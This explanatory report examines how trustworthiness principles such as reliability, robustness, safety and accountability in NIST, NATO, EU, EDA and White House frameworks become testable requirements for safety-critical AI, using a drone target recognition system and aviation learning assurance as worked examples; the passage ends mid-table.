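# Turning Trustworthiness Requirements for Safety-Critical AI into Tests: Reliability, Safety and Accountability

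## What are trustworthiness requirements, and what is a target recognition system?

A trustworthiness requirement states what an AI system must do, or what property it must have, before people who could be harmed by its errors can reasonably depend on it. Engineers write such requirements for software that steers cars, reads medical scans, helps to fly aircraft or picks out military vehicles in drone images. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Reliability, safety, accountability and a dozen related terms used in the requirements come from frameworks that governments, standards bodies and armed forces have published.

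Automatic target recognition software finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. It is a demanding case for trustworthiness requirements because the objects' owners want to hide them, good images of them are scarce, and someone may fire a weapon based on the output.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The common question of whether people can trust a machine mixes an attitude with a property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude towards those one hopes will be trustworthy, while trustworthiness is a property that they have or lack. Good evidence can justify trusting somebody who turns out not to deserve it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) applies this distinction to machines, where a system's trustworthiness influences how far people trust it but does not fully determine it. An operator may rely on a poor target recogniser because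 the display looks convincing, or ignore a good one after a single embarrassing mistake.

Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines, because on many accounts trust requires the possibility of betrayal. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledge this objection but still use the word, to mean only positive expectations of how a system will behave. The choice of word makes little difference to a tester, because a test gives evidence about the machine regardless of how its users feel.

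In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) define a system as trustworthy in a context of use insofar as it functions, over time, in line with explicit requirements set beforehand, a definition that suits testers. They also describe how users' trust can lag behind a system's trustworthiness when an update changes its behaviour and users still expect it to act like the old version. The definition's weakness is that a system could count as trustworthy by meeting a careless list of requirements. A safer definition of trustworthiness is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets what the people it affects may rightly expect of it, because this allows the requirements themselves to be questioned.

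In practice, people use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. In Thales' *Trustworthy AI*, Thomas Delavallade, an AI specialist at the French defence company, discusses target detection with a pod on Rafale fighter aircraft and says, "We simply cannot afford to not trust the system." Delavallade then asks for a trace of how the model reached its decision and which training data it relied on. These are properties of the system, so they concern its trustworthiness.

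### From a principle to something that can fail

No system can fail the principle "be reliable", because it names no task, conditions or measure. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus, gives an illustrative but unusually complete set of requirements for an imaginary target recogniser on a surveillance drone. One requirement is that the recogniser shall exceed a minimum mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, across all target classes. A test can show that a recogniser falls short of such a minimum, but the paper leaves the number as a placeholder, so the requirement can't be tested until a buyer fills it in.

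Another of their requirements is that the recogniser "shall be robust against decoys which mimic real targets". This is worded as a requirement but works like a principle, because it doesn't specify the kind of decoy or how much loss of performance the buyer would accept. A rule that 40 per cent of the images in the robustness test set must contain decoys specifies what the test includes, but not the pass mark.

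### Why a learned model is hard to specify

With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare a sentence of the specification with the lines of code that implement it, but a neural network has no such lines. Engineers use learning because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a tank looks like from above in the rain. They collect images, label them, and run an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model makes few errors on those images.

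The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the training examples are, in effect, the component's specification. This specification is incomplete, so a model that makes no errors on its training images may still err on a new one. It is also hard to tell which images the training set covers, because any two images are far apart when compared by their raw pixels.

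The computer scientist Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, put the difference in the notation of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. There an engineer shows that

M ⊨ P,

which reads "program M satisfies property P", and the proof typically covers every possible input. For a learned model Wing proposed

D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, both the data at hand and the data that the model will meet later. "Every possible input" no longer makes sense, because a model only has to work on the kinds of data that the world produces. Somebody must therefore describe those kinds in advance. As Wing pointed out, this threatens to go in a circle, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the very ones that went into building the model. Wing's suggestions were to check D by separate statistical methods, or to begin with a description simple enough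 for a person to inspect and refine it from there. The right answer also depends on the job. A model that spots cars on the road should take no notice of a dented door, whereas a model that inspects cars at the factory should notice exactly that.

Learned models fall short of older safety engineering by orders of magnitude. The National Academies committee compared the best accuracy it cited on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common expectation for safety-critical systems. The accuracy was 97.0 per cent, while the expectation was one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts photographs and the other concerns a whole system, but no plausible conversion closes the gap. The committee proposed building safety into the design around the model, for example with radar that still works when the camera's classifier fails, or with a model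 that can signal its own uncertainty.

### Inside a target recognition system

In the Airbus example, an infrared sensor on the drone produces an image. A pre-processing step resizes it to the dimensions the neural network accepts, and the chosen size is a compromise between performance on one side and speed and computing power on the other. The detector, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), then draws a rectangle around each object it finds and attaches a class, such as tank, ship or missile launcher, and a confidence score. These results go to a human operator, who makes the decision.

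Designers usually choose a cut-off score and hide detections that fall below it. A score of 0.9 means that the model is right nine times in ten only if it is calibrated, that is, if its scores match how often it is right.

Many systems use radar instead of infrared. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image, and it works at night and in nearly all weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory in the United States in 1993. The first stage, pre-screening, quickly discards ground that obviously holds no target. The second, discrimination, rejects natural clutter, such as trees, in the remaining regions. A classifier then decides what the object is, sometimes down to the model of an aircraft.

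Target recognition systems also differ in what happens after the output. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) observes that humans make most decisions in current operations, and names the Israeli missile-defence system Iron Dome and the close-in defence of ships as exceptions. In such systems, the class label can lead to a shot without a person choosing each target.

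### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that a recogniser examines 1,000 regions of an image and that 50 of them hold a vehicle. The numbers here are invented.

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a vehicle | 45 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) |
| System reports nothing | 5 (false negatives) | 935 (true negatives) |

Detection probability, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of empty regions that it reports as targets, here 15 of 950, or 1.6 per cent. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. A system with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent can therefore still be wrong in one report out of four, and that proportion rises as targets get rarer. Accuracy, the share of all regions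 that the system gets right, is even less useful, because this system scores 98 per cent and one that never reported a target would score 95 per cent.

Modern detectors draw boxes around the objects they find, and intersection over union measures how well a drawn box matches the true one. It is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and testers often accept a detection only above 0.5.

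Mean average precision summarizes performance in one number. For each class, testers lower the confidence cut-off so that recall rises, and average the precision across the recall levels. They then take the mean over all classes. A stricter version also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that draw tighter boxes score higher.

De Cacqueray and colleagues chose the looser version for the target recogniser and the strict one for a second example, a camera that locates aircraft during in-flight refuelling. Both versions produce a mean, so a recogniser that is excellent on ships and poor on trucks can score the same as one that is fair on both.

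### Where the system is supposed to work

A score means little unless the reader knows what conditions it applies to. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives the example of a factory model that looks for bad welds in photographs. Experts limited the image brightness, allowed the camera angle to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way, and let the part shift by up to 5 millimetres. Outdoor systems have many more conditions to cover. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) defines the domain of a drone detection system using scenarios that include environmental conditions, birds, landscape and the position of the sun.

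De Cacqueray and colleagues acknowledge two further difficulties in a military domain. The customer may keep operational details secret from the developer, who then has to guess the conditions. The enemy also tries to change those conditions, with decoys or with jammers that disrupt the infrared image.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Radar images are especially prone to it, because a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor setting changes. One reason they give is that a model may rely on correlations that hold only within a particular data set. Average scores on MSTAR, an American collection of vehicle images from the 1990s,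 are now so high that they are a poor way to compare methods, and the collection's limited scenes may not reflect the difficulties of real-world use.

Shift can happen inside the approved domain. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* treats data that is out of distribution for the model but still within the operational design domain as a defect in its own right. The National Academies committee, however, described the "operational domain" as the domain that the training data covers, which would make such a case impossible by definition. It is more useful to separate the approved domain from the one the training data covers, because problems often occur in conditions that the buyer approved but the training data did not include.

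### Hazards, and two kinds of checking

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For a target recogniser, one hazard is a farm lorry labelled "missile launcher" on the operator's screen, and another is a real launcher left unlabelled. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies committee called a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, and noted that this level differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft.

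A system's safety rating depends heavily on whose harm the assessment includes. De Cacqueray and colleagues gave their target recogniser Development Assurance Level E, the lowest on an aviation scale that sets how rigorous development must be, and gave the refuelling camera the next level up. They reasoned that the recogniser has no inherent safety effects, but still recommended developing it carefully for the sake of the mission. The assessment method comes from civil aviation, where the main concern is the aircraft and the people in it. If the assessment also includes people on the ground, the low rating depends on the operator catching the recogniser's mistakes.

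Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are right for its intended use. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation set" in an unrelated sense, for data used to tune a model during development.) The Airbus example shows why both matter. At system level, the recogniser must work in desert, mountains, cities, forests and on coasts. The more detailed list for the learned component omits desert. It covers snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas, and the data rules give each of these a fifth of the images. A recogniser could therefore pass verification against the detailed list and be approved to fly over desert without having been trained or tested on a single desert scene. Validation should catch this, since it includes comparing the two lists.

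### Who is involved

A developer builds the recogniser, and a buyer, usually a defence ministry, sets the requirements and accepts the finished system. Testers evaluate it and ideally have no stake in the outcome. The operator reads its output on a screen, and the commander is responsible for what the unit does with that information. The European Defence Agency working group said that military use, unlike some civil use, usually involves a formal transfer of risk and ownership from supplier to user, because the use of force belongs to the state. After that transfer, the people who know most about the training data no longer own the system.

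That leaves the people exposed to the system's errors, including a unit's own soldiers, allied forces and civilians. The working group calls anyone affected by an AI system an "AI subject". Its sub-types are people whose data was used in training, and allied, neutral and opposing parties, which it describes by the AI they develop. The driver of the farm lorry is an AI subject but fits none of these sub-types.

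## Which characteristics do the frameworks require, and how do they define them?

Governments, standards bodies and armed forces have published many lists of what a trustworthy AI system needs. Nearly all include reliability, and most include safety and accountability, but they define their terms differently. The same target recogniser can meet one official definition of robustness and fail another.

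### The lists and their standing

The main civilian list of characteristics in the United States is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with more than 240 organisations. In Europe, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The international bodies ISO and IEC jointly issued two vocabularies in 2022, TS 5723 for trustworthiness in general and 22989 for AI.

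On the military side, the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War) adopted five ethical principles in 2020, and NATO agreed on six in 2021. The British defence ministry's JSP 936, a rulebook for its own staff, applies five principles the ministry announced in 2022. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) accompanies the agency's white paper and is much longer than the other lists. The newest document is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026.

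| Source | What it lists | Date and status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including the management of harmful bias | 2023; revision in progress | Voluntary |
| EU expert group | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | 2019; the group has finished its work | Non-binding |
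| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Definitions of terms including accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience and safety | 2022 edition | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions of AI terms including reliability, robustness, controllability, transparency and accountability | 2022 edition | Voluntary |
| NATO | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | 2021; kept in the revised strategy of 2024 | Political commitment by the allies |
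| US defence department | Responsible; equitable; traceable; reliable; governable | 2020; the 2026 memorandum orders the department to update its policies | Internal policy |
| UK JSP 936 | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation; reliability | 2024 | Mandatory within the ministry |
| European Defence Agency | 45 numbered properties, from accountability to usability | May 2025, version 1.0 | None |
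| White House | Reliable; robust; steerable; controllable | June 2026 | Binding on federal agencies; creates no enforceable rights |

The civilian lists include privacy, while the NATO and US defence lists instead include governability, meaning that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. Safety has its own heading in the NIST list, shares one with robustness in the EU guidelines, and comes under reliability in NATO's principles.

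The column on legal force can mislead a buyer. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is for voluntary use, but if a ministry copies one of its definitions into a contract, that definition binds the supplier. The same applies to the European Defence Agency's white paper, which the agency offers only as "food for thought". The wording a buyer chooses can therefore matter more than the legal standing of the document it came from. None of these documents, by itself, gives an injured person a claim in court.

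Two of the American entries may soon change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The order doesn't cover the definitions of reliability, robustness or safety, although NIST could change them in the same revision. The 2026 memorandum doesn't mention the defence department's five principles. It requires the department to align all relevant policies with the new text and then review them every year, so the department could keep, change or drop the principles.

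### Why NIST starts with validity and reliability

In the NIST framework's diagram of its seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box alongside the rest because it relates to all of them. NIST takes its narrow definition of validity from a quality-management standard. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A recogniser can therefore be valid for finding ships at sea but not for finding trucks in a town.

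The case for this order is that most of the other characteristics describe how a system does its job, and they are worth little if it does the job badly. A recogniser could keep its data secret, record every decision and explain every label, but still endanger lorry drivers by mistaking a third of all lorries for missile launchers. NIST similarly gives the example of a system that is secure, transparent and protective of privacy, but undesirable because it is inaccurate.

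A safety engineer could object that reliability neither guarantees safety nor is always needed for it. A recogniser that withholds its output whenever the image is poor will often fail to do its job, but those failures may hurt nobody if the crew has other ways to look. A recogniser that meets a badly written requirement every time is reliable and may still be dangerous. NIST's position withstands this objection only because it pairs reliability with validity for a specific use and treats the pair as necessary but not sufficient.

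The idea of a base also conflicts somewhat with NIST's advice to balance the characteristics against each other, for instance by giving up some accuracy for a model that people can interpret, because a necessary condition can't be traded away completely. The two ideas are compatible if each characteristic has a minimum and is traded only above it. NIST sets no minimums and leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is a good reason to distrust any scheme that averages them into a single score.

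### Reliability

The three sources that give the most detailed wording for the main terms compare as follows.

| | NIST, mostly from ISO/IEC TS 5723 | European Defence Agency, mostly from ISO/IEC 22989 | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Behaves consistently and as intended, giving correct outputs throughout operation | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
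| Robustness | Maintains "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Maintains the performance its developers intended "under any circumstances" | Maintains "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even outside intended conditions |
| Safety | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | A heading without a definition | No definition |
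| Accountability | No definition; depends on transparency | "State of being answerable for actions, decisions and performance" | No definition; a duty of commanders and agency heads |

The White House's definition of reliability is almost the same as NIST's but omits the time interval. Whether a system passes a test can depend on that interval. Suppose a buyer requires a recogniser to find 85 per cent of vehicles. It finds 90 per cent during the first two hours of a flight, then its infrared camera warms up and the share drops to 70 per cent. The recogniser fails if the contract specifies a four-hour flight. Without a specified duration, the supplier can test it for an hour and report a pass, unless the contract lists a warm camera among the "given conditions".

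A neural network that never changes can still become unreliable, because armies buy new vehicles and learn new ways to hide old ones. The time interval therefore matters even though software doesn't wear out, and NIST explains that it may be the system's whole lifetime.

The European Defence Agency's definition of reliability is stricter but less specific. It requires outputs to be "consistently" correct, which, read literally, allows no errors, so no learned model could qualify. It also doesn't mention conditions or duration. The annex includes resistance to adversarial inputs among its suggested measures of reliability, although robustness has its own entry. A separate entry for dependability, the "ability to perform as and when required", is closer to what NIST calls reliability. A supplier with one contract based on the annex and another based on TS 5723 would have to run different reliability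 tests for each.

Other frameworks define reliability differently. The EU expert group calls a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, which is close to NIST's definition of robustness. NATO and the US defence department describe reliability mainly as a duty to test. An AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and people must test and assure it within those uses for as long as it is in service. One advantage is that somebody has to write down what the system is for. But the requirement sets no level that the results must reach, so a department could test a poor recogniser thoroughly, record the poor results, and still comply.

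### Robustness

No test can establish that a system performs well "under any circumstances", because testers can run only a finite number of trials and a single failure in an untried condition would refute the claim. No real recogniser meets the definition either, since none can detect a tank when mud covers the camera lens. The agency attributes the wording to ISO/IEC 22989, so its working group did not introduce the problem.

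Its annex contains a better candidate under another name, "model correctness", which comes from a draft aviation standard. It is defined as the ability to maintain performance in all nominal conditions within the operational design domain. Covering all of these conditions is still a strong requirement, but a buyer writes down the domain's limits, and testers can sample conditions within them.

The American wording errs in the other direction. Two kinds of weather are "a variety of circumstances", so a supplier could meet the definition with very little effort. The White House memorandum extends the definition to conditions the system was not intended for, which is a serious demand because enemies try to create such conditions. It also refers to a system maintaining *a* level of performance, where NIST has *its* level. A recogniser that finds 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 60 per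 cent in fog has not maintained its level, but it has maintained a level if the buyer accepts 60 per cent. The change may be accidental, but the memorandum's version is arguably more useful, since some loss of performance in fog is unavoidable and the practical question is how much the buyer will accept.

Of the three definitions, only NIST's adds that the system should minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. A recogniser could do this by showing no label when an image is unlike anything in its training data. Such a system would score worse on detection but might still be the better choice for use above people.

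### Safety

Under NIST's definition, a system is unsafe if it can lead, under defined conditions, to even one state that endangers people, property or the environment. Older engineering standards define safety by the amount of risk that remains. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk. Both are among the 56 standards in the European Defence Agency's *Standards and Regulations Annex* (2025). Under ISO 26262, engineers may accept a dangerous state if it is rare enough and they can justify the remaining risk, which is how regulators treat cars and aircraft in practice.

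Neither kind of definition is easy to apply to weapons, because a missile that works as intended endangers life and property under defined conditions. A definition for target recognition has to separate harm that a commander lawfully intends from harm that nobody intended, such as a strike on a farm lorry or the unit's own vehicles. The British principle on bias and harm mitigation comes closest to doing this, since it concerns unexpected and unintended harm.

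The White House memorandum does not define safety or list it among the required properties. The European Defence Agency's text has a chapter headed "Safety Properties", with entries for self-protection against reverse engineering and misuse, autonomy, levels of autonomy in weapons, certification, and the sovereignty of member states. None of these entries defines safety, and all are marked "None" for metrics. Without a definition in these military texts, a buyer who wants a safety requirement for a recogniser will have to take one from civilian engineering and adapt it.

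### Accountability: a property of systems or a duty of people?

The European Defence Agency lists accountability under "AI Performance metrics", immediately before accuracy, which treats it as something a model can have more or less of. But it defines accountability as the state of being answerable, and a neural network can't be answerable because it can't explain itself to an inquiry, pay compensation or be removed from command. The annex separately defines responsibility as an obligation to act and take decisions, which also makes sense only for people and organisations.

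Engineers still have good reason to include accountability in their requirements, because a system's design can make it easy or impossible to find out who did what. If a recogniser doesn't store the image, the label and the software version behind each detection, no inquiry can establish whether the model, the operator or the commander made the mistake. NIST likewise connects accountability to transparency, and it recommends tracking where training data came from. It lists accountability among the characteristics of AI systems, but notes that accountability also depends on an organisation's processes, the setting outside the system and the roles of the people involved.

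Most of the military lists make people directly responsible. Under the US defence department's principles, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. NATO requires clear human responsibility, and the British principle adds that the means of human control must be clearly defined throughout a system's life. The EU expert group requires more for the people affected, including audits, reports of negative impacts, and redress when something goes wrong.

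The two approaches lead to different checks. An engineer can examine whether a system keeps usable records. To find out whether people are accountable, an auditor has to ask who holds the duty, who can demand an answer, and what happens if the answer is poor. Each check covers something the other misses. Even complete logs are of little use if no officer has to read them, and a commander who is formally responsible can't give much of an answer if the system kept no record of what it displayed.

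### The American memorandum of June 2026

The White House policy has four pillars. Under *Adoption*, agencies must speed up their use of AI, remove unnecessary barriers, and make the most advanced models available without delay. Under *Adaptation*, they must use commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires this. *Assurance* sets out the required properties and mandates rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. *Accountability* forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

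Two of the assurance terms, steerability and controllability, are uncommon in the other lists. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The term suits a general-purpose model, which can pursue many objectives, better than a recogniser that only labels vehicles. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary. The European Defence Agency's definition requires that a human or other outside agent be able to intervene, but doesn't include monitoring the results.

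Assurance also has a contractual side. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that military personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to keep systems available in a conflict, and it also prevents suppliers from quietly replacing the version that testers evaluated. However, waiting for approval could delay an urgent repair.

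The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests, because the duties it gives commanders concern the Constitution, civil liberties, and the privacy of American citizens. These duties do not cover a wrong label that leads to a strike on foreign civilians, although the general requirement to follow applicable law still does, and the memorandum's opening mentions minimising harm to civilians as a benefit of AI. Nobody outside the government can enforce any of this in court. Suppliers face more direct pressure, because agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

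The memorandum replaces the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Those methods may be classified, and the White House requires publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not learn what "reliable" means in an American acceptance test.

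### The EU AI Act

Unlike the lists above, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, is a statute with fines. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices. Its most detailed rules are for high-risk systems, which include safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and software that sorts job applications. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

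Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act contain the requirements for the high-risk system itself. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* also requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't define robustness or give a figure for an appropriate level. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so most of the precision has to come from technical standards.

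Military target recognition is outside the EU AI Act, which excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. *Recital 24* gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law already governs military operations. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, describes the excluded systems as those *designed* exclusively for such purposes, but the Act's test is the purpose for which they are marketed or used. If an army lends its target recognition system to the border police to look for lorries, the Act applies to that use, even though the system was designed only for military purposes.

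The Act covers road vehicles and aircraft only indirectly. Its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to these products, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under the laws for each sector. The European Union moved machinery into the same group when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, although the Commission may limit particular requirements where medical law already gives at least equal protection.

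The same amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union said it did this because standards and national authorities were behind schedule. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards had appeared. Most of the bans on the most harmful practices took effect in February 2025, and the amendments did not change the military exclusion.

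Systems already on the market are exempt from the new requirements as long as their design does not change significantly. For example, a manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a medical scanner's AI before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

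## How does a principle become a requirement that can be tested?

Engineers turn a principle such as "AI must be reliable" into a testable requirement in several steps. They choose the characteristic that matters, describe the intended use and what could go wrong, and write a requirement for the whole system. From this they work out what the learned component must do, what data it needs, how to measure its performance and what score it must reach. Finally, they provide evidence that the component reached that score.

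The table follows one chain for a target recogniser on a surveillance drone. The system requirement and the 40 per cent rule come from the Airbus example by de Cacqueray and colleagues. The other entries are illustrations.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Military AI must be reliable |
| Characteristic | Robustness |
| Intended use and hazard | A drone searches for missile launchers, and the recogniser labels a dummy beside a farm as a real one |
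| System requirement | The recogniser withstands decoys that imitate real targets |
| Component requirement | In infrared images from 2 to 4 kilometres, the model tells real launchers from inflatable and wooden dummies |
| Data requirement | Decoys appear in 40 per cent of the images in the robustness test set, half of them inflatable and half wooden |
| Metric and threshold | The model labels at most 10 per cent of dummies as launchers and still finds at least 85 per cent of real launchers |
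| Evidence | Results for a named model version on images its developers have never used |

None of these steps follows from the one above by logic alone. A developer can't infer from the word "reliable" that the enemy owns inflatable launchers, so somebody who knows this has to tell them. The hazard then determines which errors to limit. If the worst outcome is a strike on a farm, the threshold should limit false launcher labels, and if it is an undetected launcher, misses.

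Engineers record the links between the steps, a practice known as traceability. They can follow the links down to check whether anyone has dropped a requirement, or up from a test to see why it exists. In the Airbus paper, the decoy requirement goes from the system to the data and skips the component.

### Aviation's W-shaped process

Civil aviation has worked out this chain in unusual detail. Aircraft engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process: on the way down they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and then for parts, and on the way up they test each level against its requirements. This works poorly for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean proposed joining two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained and tested model, and the second with that model running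 on the aircraft's hardware.

The name for this approach is learning assurance. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, describes what each stage should produce.

| Stage | What engineers do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the component's requirements from the system's and define its operational design domain | A traced list of requirements, including rules for the data |
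| Data management | Collect, label, clean and divide the data | Separate training, validation and test sets, with records of where the data came from |
| Learning preparation | Choose the type of model, the training method and acceptable scores | A planned architecture and targets |
| Training | Fit models to the training set and compare them on the validation set | A trained model and its training records |
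| Learning verification | Measure performance, stability and robustness, chiefly with the test set | Results for the safety assessment and a fixed description of the model |
| Implementation | Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware | An executable version |
| Implementation verification | Test the converted model again, including with its sensors | Evidence that conversion did not degrade it |
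| Final review | Check whether the data and tests covered the whole domain | Confirmation, or a list of gaps |

The second V matters because a model can change when engineers prepare it to run on the aircraft. For example, they may store its numbers less precisely to save memory, and the model may then lose a few borderline detections. Under the EASA guidance, any such change that affects the model's behaviour goes back to the learning stages for verification.

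The guidance also protects the test set's independence. If developers respond to a poor result by correcting the data and retraining, they have used the test to improve the model. The old test set may then no longer be independent, and they may need a new one.

In the first stage, applicants trace each condition in the component's domain to the matching condition in the system's domain. They also add conditions that matter only to the component, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. If the model works well in only part of the system's domain, the component's domain can be narrower. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for this refinement. In a trial on a neural-network collision avoidance system, the procedure produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use.

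To check whether a data set is complete, engineers can divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. Three conditions with ten ranges each give 1,000 cells, and two more such conditions raise the number to 100,000. But the cells cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

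The most mathematical objective concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in use. EASA asks for a bound of the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where G is the gap, ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. A classic result from statistical learning theory gives

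G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Suppose that d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, and that the developer has ten million images. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula limits the gap only to 55 percentage points. Getting the limit down to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models, and suggests bounds calculated from a large separate test set instead. Either kind assumes that the data in use resemble the data sampled, and an enemy with new decoys can break that assumption.

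### Which parts are in force?

In early December 2026, the aviation standard for learned components was still a draft. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are preparing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. It covers models that learn from labelled examples before delivery and then stay fixed. Slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and mid-2027 for a companion document on use cases. De Cacqueray and colleagues worked from a 2024 draft, so the final text may differ from the process they followed.

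EASA's framework is also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds other AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and operations where the human user is remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still presented the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

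Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will not yet accept learned components at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, because experience with them is limited and some of the hardest objectives lack an agreed way to meet them. The guidance also excludes models that keep learning in service. It does not bind air forces, because military aircraft fall outside EASA's legal remit and each country certifies its own. An air force can still write the process into a contract.

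### The Airbus example, from requirements to data quotas

The refuelling camera in the Airbus paper is a fairly good example of turning a principle into a testable requirement. The system must operate under clear and cloudy skies. For the learned component, this means covering sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons. Each condition must supply a quarter of the images in most of the data sets, and each image must be labelled with its lighting condition. A reviewer can trace each step and find the weak one, a rule that assigns these labels by the image's average brightness. Brightness may separate sunny images from cloudy ones, but it can hardly separate a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon.

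The target recogniser's chain has more gaps.

| System requirement | Component requirement | Data rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operate by day and night | Day, night and the transition between them | One third of images each |
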